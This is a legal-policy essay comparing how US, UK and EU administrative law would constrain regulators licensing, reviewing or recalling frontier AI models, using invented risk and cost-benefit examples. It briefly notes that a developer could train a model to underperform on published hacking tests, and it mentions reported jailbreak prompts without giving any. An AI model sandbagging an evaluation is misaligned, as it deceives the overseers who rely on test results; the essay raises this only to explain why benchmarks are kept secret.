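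The opinion said that this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could decide in the first instance what counted as significant, and it did not need scientific certainty. But it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, and it had not tried to do so. The four justices also warned that, without such a requirement, the statute might delegate so much power that it was unconstitutional. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought the relevant provision did delegate too much power to be constitutional.

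An AI regulator could easily make OSHA's mistake. It might reason that any model able to write attack code is dangerous, that nobody has shown a safe level of this ability, and that no such model may therefore be sold until its developer proves it harmless. If the statute said only "safe", a judge who followed the benzene opinion would require the regulator to make a finding about the risk from the particular model. But the opinion accepts that Congress can put the burden of proof on the company, as it has done for some toxic substances. A licensing statute would probably do that, since licence applicants usually have to prove their case. The benzene rule would then help a developer fighting a recall more than one asking for permission.

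The two illustrations differ by a factor of a million, and they do not settle whether to count risk per year or over a working life. Industry witnesses had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. For a single worker, that is a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year, which sounds small. Over a working life of 45 years, it comes to 1 in 2,000, which is not far from the odds that the justices thought a reasonable person might act on.

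Measuring risk per person works even less well for a disaster that hits many people at once. A model might have a 1 in 200 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 50 Americans. If all 340 million residents are equally exposed, each has a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion, which is lower than the odds in the chlorinated-water example. Few people would call the model's risk insignificant for that reason. A court applying the benzene opinion to AI would have to decide whether "significant" refers to the risk to each person or the risk of the event. The opinion does not help with this because its examples are all about individuals.

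The rule only delayed OSHA, which adopted the 1 part per million limit again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. The rule can also support a decision to do nothing. A Department of Justice brief recounts that the Labor Secretary later declined to lower the limits on dust in cottonseed oil mills after finding too little evidence that lower limits would substantially reduce a significant risk. Medical experts had unanimously recommended health checks for the workers. Test results for AI models are currently inconclusive most of the time, so a regulator reluctant to offend developers could often use the same reasoning.

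### Clear permission for large powers

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a leading case on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court held that the EPA's authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it force a national move away from coal, because Congress had not clearly granted so large a power. The same year, the Court held that OSHA's statute, which aims at "safe and healthful working conditions", did not authorise a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The benzene case involved the same statute, so OSHA had now lost twice when relying on its broad language, for different reasons.

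The doctrine's latest test concerned emergency tariffs. President Trump had imposed duties on goods from nearly every country under a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Supreme Court rejected this use of the statute by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice Roberts observed that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century, and that trillions of dollars were at stake by the government's own figures. He also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, reasoning that emergencies are a convenient excuse for taking power from Congress.

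But The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out that the Court split three ways, and only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the Chief Justice on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The Chief Justice answered that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, but he left open whether the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

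Anthropic could have argued against the June order that control over who may use the leading AI models is a major question, and that a provision about military intelligence does not clearly grant that power. The government would have replied that export control is foreign policy and that Congress has explicitly given the executive power over exports. Only three justices in the tariff case relied on the major questions doctrine, so it is hard to predict whether Anthropic's argument would have succeeded.

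A new licensing statute would remove most of the difficulty. The major questions doctrine requires Congress to be clear only about who decides. Congress would meet that requirement by providing that a commission may refuse to license any frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk, even though "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard. The doctrine might still apply to an extreme use of the power. If a commission with the power to license individual models announced that it would license none before 2029, it would in effect impose a national moratorium, and a court might ask where Congress had authorised that.

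*Loper Bright* has a similar limit. Judges would decide for themselves whether "release" includes giving a model to a company's own staff, or whether a fine-tuned copy is a new model. But the Court recognised that Congress sometimes leaves a choice to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then finds the outer limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them. "Unreasonable risk" is such a phrase. A judge would probably accept that clearing a model with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster and refusing it were both within those limits, especially as courts usually defer to agencies on technical facts.

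How much this matters depends on who controls the agency. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what an agency does. It probably will, but a president can now also replace the head of an AI commission over their interpretation of "unreasonable risk". The same model could then be judged too dangerous in December and acceptable in February, even though neither its test results nor the statute had changed.

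### Purposes in Britain and agencies in the EU

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for being vague. If Parliament let a minister license frontier models "as he thinks fit", judges would have to apply the Act, but they would still treat his discretion as limited.

In *Padfield*, dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the prices the Milk Marketing Board paid them. A statute let the minister refer such complaints to a committee of investigation. He refused, partly because the committee might uphold the complaint and he would then be expected to act on it. The House of Lords held that Parliament had given him the power to deal with genuine complaints, and that wanting to avoid embarrassment was not a good reason for refusing to use it.

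A minister with a wide power over AI would be open to the same challenge if he held back a model to protect a British competitor, or cleared one because its developer had promised to build a data centre in his constituency. Such reasons would be difficult to prove because officials seldom write them down, though in *Padfield* the minister's department had given its reasons in a letter. A minister who wrote that he considered the model too dangerous would be pursuing the purpose of the Act, however little danger he was prepared to tolerate. Even after the farmers won in *Padfield*, the minister sent their complaint to the committee, which agreed with them, and then declined to change the prices.

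EU law pays more attention to which body holds a power. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy under a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, which a court could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic policy.

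The 2014 short-selling judgment, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, relaxed this a little. Short selling means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, as a bet that the price will fall. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban the practice in an emergency, and Britain argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the regulation set conditions. The agency could impose a ban only if there was a threat to financial markets or the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders, and national regulators had failed to deal with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months.

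If the EU created a separate agency to license frontier models in the "public interest" without further instructions, these two cases would be the best basis for challenging the scheme. It would probably survive if the law set conditions like those for short selling in the 2014 case, though those conditions did not specify how large the threat to financial stability had to be.

The cases are of little use for challenging the EU's present powers over AI. The Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model, and the AI Office, which does the technical work, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. *Meroni* limits what an institution can hand to other bodies, so it has little bearing on a power that the legislature gave the Commission directly. The AI Act lets the Commission use that power where "necessary and appropriate", a phrase about as open-ended as the American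 ones. A developer who thought a recall excessive would have to rely mainly on proportionality.

### One model under four mandates

A hypothetical case shows the effect of different statutory wording. A company applies to release a model. The regulator's analysts estimate a 1 in 200 chance each year that someone will use it for a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage, but they acknowledge that the true chance could be as low as 1 in 2,000 or as high as 1 in 50. The model would provide $12 million a year in benefits to its users and the company. A real frontier model would be worth far more, but this example uses a small figure to keep the decision close.

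The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage. On the central estimate, it is $1 billion divided by 200, or $5 million a year, and the range is $500,000 to $20 million. The table gives the result under four possible mandates.

| Mandate | If the chance is 1 in 2,000 | If it is 1 in 200 | If it is 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release must be in the public interest | Either answer | Either answer | Either answer |
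| Release must pose no unreasonable risk | Either answer | Either answer | Either answer |
| Yearly chance of a $1 billion loss must be below 1 in 1,000 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Benefits must exceed expected losses | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Under the public-interest mandate or the unreasonable-risk mandate, a regulator could clear the model because it is worth $7 million a year more than it is expected to cost. Another could refuse it, reasoning that a 1 in 200 chance each year is nearly a 5% chance over a decade, and that hospitals and their patients should not bear that risk so that other people can gain $12 million a year. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about whether a large loss is worse than its average cost suggests and whether it matters who suffers it. A court could uphold both decisions. Even the benzene rule would allow both, because it limits when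 a regulator may act against a risk but does not require it to act.

By enacting either numerical mandate, the legislature settles that disagreement itself. A limit of 1 in 1,000 protects people from large losses whatever the model is worth, while a cost-benefit test allows a large risk if the model is valuable enough. On these figures, the benefits exceed the expected losses if the chance of the attack is below about 1 in 83. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 83, the probability limit requires refusal and the cost-benefit test requires approval. The central estimate of 1 in 200 falls in that range, so a regulator who judged it the best estimate would know what to do under either mandate.

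Under each numerical mandate, the decision depends on which estimate in the analysts' range the regulator uses. The model passes the probability limit at the low estimate, for example, but fails the cost-benefit test at the high one. The statute would have to specify which estimate counts, and few legislators would think to do so. Averaging the estimates does not avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights. If the analysts think the chance is either 1 in 200 or 1 in 50, the cost-benefit answer changes from approval to refusal once they give the higher figure a weight of more than about 47%, and they cannot determine from any test whether the right weight is 40% or 50%.

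Regulators must also decide whether to count all the risk or only what the model adds. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If attackers could carry out nine-tenths of the attacks with a rival's product, the release adds a yearly risk of only 1 in 2,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000. This sensibly measures what a refusal would achieve. But if every developer can use the argument, each model may meet the limit because the other models are available.

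A limit on the risk from each model also does not limit the number of models. Ten models that each carried an independent 1 in 1,100 chance of such an attack in a year would all pass, but the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 1 in 110.

Rare disasters affect the cost-benefit test most. Suppose one analyst adds a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a much worse attack, costing $200 billion. That raises the expected loss by $10 million to $15 million, and the regulator must refuse. Nobody can test whether the chance is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000. At the lower probability, the total would be $6 million and the regulator would have to approve.

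A numerical mandate moves much of the discretion from the choice of values to the method of estimation, where it can be harder to see. An official who chooses the cautious end of a range of estimates seems only to be doing statistics, and a judge is less likely to interfere with that. Voters can object more easily when a minister refuses a model in the public interest, because the minister has openly made a judgement.

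The cost-benefit test is still useful because it leaves the regulator no choice when the analysts' whole range lies on one side of the line. If even the highest estimate were 1 in 100, the test would require approval, and an official who disliked the company could refuse only by changing the estimate. A developer can challenge an estimate with evidence, which is hard to do with an official's idea of the public interest.

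The limit also has to be set at a useful level. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on what telephone companies pay, and the Supreme Court replied that a cap of $5 trillion would meet their demand without restraining anyone. An AI statute that allowed any model with a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 20 would be precise, but every estimate in the invented case would fall below that limit.

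A legislature could go further and write the method into the statute. It could require the regulator to use the average estimate, count only the added risk and include every loss above a certain size. This would remove much of the regulator's discretion, but it would also fix in law a new and disputed way of measuring AI risk. In the invented case, the analysts' highest estimate is forty times their lowest. Alternatively, the legislature could let the regulator choose the method but require it to publish its choice before it knows which company's model it will assess first.

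## Setting criteria, deadlines and limits before deciding

A regulator with a vague mandate can narrow it by publishing in advance how it will use the power. Suppose Congress tells a commission to prevent "unreasonable risk" from frontier models. Before any company applies, the commission might publish this policy:

- It reviews every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any smaller model that can complete a listed set of hacking tasks.
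- It refuses release if its central estimate of the added chance of a $1 billion attack is above 1 in 500 a year.
- It decides within 30 days and may take another 30 if it gives written reasons. If it misses the deadline, the developer may release the model.
- It can allow release, attach conditions, limit access to named users, delay the release or refuse it.
- Every restriction lapses after six months unless the commission renews it on fresh evidence.

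Any official who followed this policy would refuse a model with a 1 in 200 chance of enabling such an attack. If the commission then approved a rival's model with a 1 in 150 chance, the first company could show a judge both decisions. American courts hold agencies to their own regulations, a principle the Supreme Court applied in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a deportation case. The policy would not prove that 1 in 500 is the right limit, and under *Whitman* it could not make up for a statute that gave no guidance.

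### The gaps in Executive Order 14409

The June executive order settles few of these points. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using a classified threshold that concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Government access lasts up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order sets no standard of evidence, lists no outcomes, and provides no appeal or expiry date. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, gives no one the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took 60 days.

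The 30 days also apply only to the period before the developer shares the model with trusted partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that step and public release, which was at least 12 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The administration conceded little by denying that the executive order creates a licensing system. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. The denial also applies only to "this section", and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department based the June export-control order on export law, not on the executive order, so the Center for American Progress reads too much into the text when it calls the June order a stark contradiction of the denial.

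The Center's practical complaint, that the review is voluntary only in name, is stronger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes licensing in general, calls the review a "licensing system in disguise" and expects retaliation against companies that refuse tests, though it bases this on only one company's experience. It also wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a statute.

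### A framework that only participants have seen

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework before the White House finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the threshold but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

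Officials previewed the finished framework for companies, including Nvidia, on 4 August. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In September, Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of left and right wanted the framework published.

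Outsiders have learned little since then about how the review works. The Commerce Department's testing centre used to publish assessments of models, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told it to pause while they implemented the order. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent head. It also cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration appears not to have published how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took or what it decided. GPT-5.6 remains the best-documented case, and OpenAI released it before the framework was finished.

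In *R (Lumba) v Home Secretary* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that conflicted with its published one. The published policy presumed that they would be released after their sentences, but under the unpublished policy the Home Office kept nearly all of them in custody. People need to know what a policy is to argue that it should not apply to them.

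Under a similar rule in the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency may not disadvantage someone through a general policy that it should have published but did not, unless that person actually knew about it. A start-up not invited to the August meeting might invoke this rule, but the government would reply that the framework is voluntary and so disadvantages nobody.

### What officials have good reason to withhold

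De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a test for the framework. Developers, customers and members of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model covered, how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. She accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical benchmarks should stay classified.

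The security case for classifying the benchmarks is strong. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on those tasks and leave its other abilities intact. A test might also depend on an unfixed software flaw, and publishing that test would directly help attackers. A foreign government might even learn from the pass mark which attacks American officials think they cannot stop.

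None of this justifies hiding the deadline or the list of possible outcomes, which wouldn't help an attacker. On which models to cover, De Mooy points to export rules that published encryption key lengths and processor speeds while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability is harder to quantify than key length, but officials could still publish a description, such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human help", and keep the tests for it secret.

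The trusted partners are a more difficult case because a spy could use a list of which ones hold an unreleased model. De Mooy puts their number at roughly 100. The risk of spying is a reason to withhold some names, but not the criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Center for American Progress warns that, without any criteria, an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's. The example is hypothetical, but the order's text would not prevent it.

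### When the deadline passes

De Mooy wants a model's release to go ahead when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its grounds. American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Under the law at the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence too thin, though she could not show that the drug was dangerous. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a new drug needed the FDA's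 approval.

A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. But Kelsey's method also shows that officials can easily get around a deadline by asking for more information, and another official may do so for worse reasons. An AI regulator could limit itself to one such pause per application, after which a named official would have to sign either a release or a restriction.

The regulator still needs a default in case the official signs neither, and the right one depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Defaulting to release is tolerable if the developer will run the model on its own computers, because a later recall can still work. If the developer will publish the weights, the default should be refusal until the regulator decides.

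### The EU's public definitions and open-ended powers

The EU's AI Act publicly defines the models it covers. Article 51 concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread at scale, and could significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

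A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, has such capabilities. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on listed criteria such as its number of business users, and can change the threshold as technology advances.

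The comparison with the most advanced models keeps the definition up to date, but a model that can shut down a power grid could fall outside the definition once better models appear, even though it is still dangerous. The fixed figure partly corrects this, because a model trained above it stays within the presumption unless the Commission raises the figure.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, but it must state its reasons and set a deadline for the company.

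Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The next item in the list lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model without that condition. The only condition that applies to both powers is that their use be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act makes it easier to recall a model than to require better safeguards. A court would probably prevent this by applying the principle of proportionality, but the legislature could have prevented it by adding a clause. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and no expiry date for a restriction.

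The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own risk levels and decides in advance which it will accept, though the AI Office can object to this standard. The company sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release but does not wait for permission.

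### American laws that let developers write the standard

California leaves more for developers to decide. Its law has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and most of its duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. But each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk and publishes them in a safety framework. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework, so a company that commits to less is less exposed to these penalties.

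In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul secured amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois will add outside audits, but none of these states has given officials a standard for stopping a release.

The main federal proposal also focuses on disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They later introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill uses California's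 figure of 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Whether a federal law would replace the state laws is still disputed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

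### Fixed rules and open standards

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make most sense for situations that recur often. Developers release few frontier models each year, and the dangers differ from one to the next, which favours a standard for judging risk. But every application needs a deadline, and every developer needs to know whether the law covers it, so fixed rules suit deadlines and coverage.

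Even a simple rule about coverage can go out of date. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of hacking skill falls by two-thirds each year. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would be above the American threshold, but an equally skilled model trained next year would need only about 7 × 10²⁵ and fall below it. Developers can also plan their training to stay under the threshold. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, which makes this harder but doesn't address gains in efficiency. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to select models for closer testing, and would let officials update the criteria.

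Open-ended standards make favouritism harder to detect. In 2011 the US Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. A federal judge held in 2013 that her decision was politically motivated. He could compare it with how the FDA had treated other drugs. A judge reviewing a decision on an AI model would find such a comparison much harder if the criteria and all earlier decisions were secret.

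### The rule against fettering

A British regulator can also bind itself too tightly. When Parliament gives a public body discretion, the body must not apply its own policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Lawyers call this error fettering discretion.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The company applied for a government investment grant after spending more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Officials refused because their policy excluded any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a policy could be so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as officials were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

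A British AI regulator could therefore publish a limit of 1 in 500 and normally apply it. But if a developer whose model exceeded the limit, at 1 in 200, offered to supply the model only to hospital security teams, the regulator would have to consider the offer. The regulator could avoid this duty only if Parliament put the limit in the Act itself.

American agencies have more freedom to bind themselves. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let officials use a published table to decide whether there was work that a disability claimant could do, without proving it again in each case. A rigid American rule would leave less room for favouritism, but it might force the regulator to refuse the hospital version of the model. Under the British approach, the regulator can reduce that risk by publishing each exception and the reason for it.

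### Who sets the standard in an audit

A regulator can also fetter its discretion by letting someone else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A British regulator that approved every model that passed an audit would be open to the same challenge.

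The risk also exists in the United States. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft Great American AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing centre would certify private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers' compliance with the transparency requirements, and each large developer would have to retain one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms. If auditors ended up deciding what counts as acceptable, firms that depend on developers for business would set much of the standard.

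Financial regulators made a similar mistake with credit ratings. From the 1970s, American rules increasingly relied on private agencies to identify safe bonds, although the bonds' issuers paid for the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove the ratings from their rules.

The White House Accord also has a timing problem. According to CNA, the external auditors are due by the end of December, but the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to check. The Associated Press also notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

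The Federation of American Scientists would instead use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's evaluation standards, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money. But the centres already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might find it harder to tell the NSA that it was wrong than to tell a developer such as OpenAI.

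A regulator that uses private auditors can keep control of the standard by setting the pass mark itself, choosing the auditor for each company, and retesting some of the models that pass. Retesting requires skilled staff and computing power, and the Commerce Department's centre has a budget of $10 million a year.

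## Hearing the developer and others affected

A regulator with good published criteria can still get the facts about a particular model wrong. Its testers may have used an old version or misread a log, and often only the developer would notice. Suppose a regulator's staff conclude that a released model helps users break into hospital networks. A fair procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The regulator tells the developer that it is considering a recall, and on what grounds.
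2. It hands over the evidence, including the testers' prompts and the model's answers.
3. It gives the developer enough time to rerun the tests and reply.
4. An official who has no stake in the result, and has not already made up their mind, takes the decision.
5. If the danger is too urgent for any of this, the regulator acts first, holds the hearing soon afterwards and is willing to reverse itself.

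Notice, disclosure and time to reply mainly protect accuracy. A developer who hears only that its model is "unsafe" can do little more than deny it. If the developer can see the test prompts, its engineers might find that the testers had switched off a filter that every customer's copy has. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that prior notice would have let Anthropic clear up a technical misunderstanding of this kind.

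A hearing also shows respect for the people a decision affects. This reason is weaker for a corporation than for a person. But the June export-control order also cut off Anthropic's foreign engineers from the company's own models because of their nationality, so they had a good claim to an explanation.

These steps also limit officials' power. An official who has to disclose the evidence before acting will find it harder to assemble a justification later or to punish a company for its politics. Requiring an unbiased decision-maker serves the same purpose, though American courts do not insist that investigators and decision-makers be completely separate. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a medical board both investigate a doctor and decide whether to suspend his licence. Courts are stricter about financial interests, and an official who owned shares in a rival developer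 would have to stand aside.

Outside testers can be biased too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for general-purpose AI models, requires the European Commission to consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with the developer or any of its competitors in the past 12 months. It also lets the developer object to the expert in writing.

### The three-factor test

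How much of a hearing the US Constitution requires depends on a test from a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency wrote to George Eldridge that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied in writing, but the agency stopped his payments. An oral hearing would have come later, and people in his position waited over a year for a decision. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, held that the agency did not have to hold an oral hearing first. He weighed three factors:

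- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge would have received all the benefits he had missed if he had won later. His case depended on medical reports, which officials could judge well enough on paper, and his representative could read the whole file. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required an oral hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a mistake could leave someone with nothing to live on.

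Test results are documents, as Eldridge's evidence was, so a written reply will often be enough for an AI developer. But Eldridge could get back pay if he won, whereas the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts award damages, so a developer could not use it to recover sales lost in a wrongful recall. The developer's private interest is therefore weightier than the Court thought Eldridge's was.

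The risk of error is hard to measure even with plenty of data. Critics of the benefits system pointed out that 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions were wrong, while the government, counting differently, put the overall reversal rate at 3.3%. Powell gave neither figure much weight. AI regulators have made too few decisions to have even a disputed error rate.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test compares only accuracy and cost, and so leaves out respect for the person. This criticism is serious in a benefits case, but it matters less in a dispute between a regulator and a large developer, where accuracy and cost are most of what is at stake.

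### A reported flaw in a released model

Suppose a security researcher reports a prompt that makes a released model write working code for shutting down hospital computers. The regulator can suspend the model immediately or first give the developer three days to answer. As in the earlier invented case, the model is worth $12 million a year to its users and the company, or about $33,000 a day. The regulator thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the report is mistaken and that the developer could prove it within three days.

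If the prompt is already on a public forum, harm could come within hours. The analysts might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion attack for each day the model stays available, after allowing for the chance that the report is wrong. Giving the developer three days' notice would then have an expected cost of $3 million. If the regulator instead suspends the model immediately and hears the developer three days later, a mistaken suspension would cost about $100,000. With a 1 in 4 chance of a mistake, the expected cost is $25,000, so the regulator should suspend the model before hearing the developer.

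If only the researcher and the regulator know the prompt, and anyone else would need weeks to find it, the daily chance of harm might be 1 in 1 million. Giving the developer three days' notice then has an expected cost of $3,000, less than the $25,000 expected cost of suspending the model by mistake. The regulator should send the developer the report and wait for its answer.

The answer also depends on how soon the later hearing is held. If it is held after three days, acting first has the lower expected cost when the daily chance of an attack is above 1 in 120,000. If the developer had to wait 30 days, a mistaken suspension would cost about $1 million, and the daily chance would have to be above 1 in 12,000. A regulator that can arrange a hearing quickly therefore has a better case for acting before it.

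Courts do not calculate the balance like this, and the daily chances would be guesses. In practice, the two sides would argue mostly about how soon an attacker could use the flaw. Even in an emergency, an official can call the developer, which may be able to block the prompt and make a suspension unnecessary.

The June order is hard to place between these two cases. Anthropic apparently knew of the complaint before the letter arrived, though it said it had received only verbal evidence. If outsiders could already use the jailbreak, the Commerce Department had a reason to act before holding a hearing, but it would still have needed to hold one afterward.

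### Secret evidence

The best evidence about a model's hacking ability may be classified. The leading American case on this problem is *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies developing windfarms in Oregon, near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, concluded that the deal threatened national security. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

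The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's findings. The D.C. Circuit accepted that it could not judge whether the windfarms threatened national security, but held that it could judge whether the government had heard Ralls fairly. A developer in Anthropic's position could make a similar claim against an export-control order.

Ralls had met officials and given them evidence. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014), the court found this insufficient because Ralls could not address the committee's concerns without knowing what they were. The government could keep classified material secret, but it had to disclose the unclassified evidence and let Ralls respond. The ruling would count against a regulator that met with a developer several times but never showed it the test results.

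A law firm's note, *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, reports that a lower court then ordered the committee to give Ralls the unclassified material, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation. The statute allowed up to 90 days for the process, including the President's decision, so the committee had time to do this from the start.

The same court went further on 18 August 2026, when Judge Garcia (2026) ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Defense Secretary had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which damaged its reputation and barred it from some government contracts. In October 2024 he withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one based on additional evidence that he had not shown Hesai.

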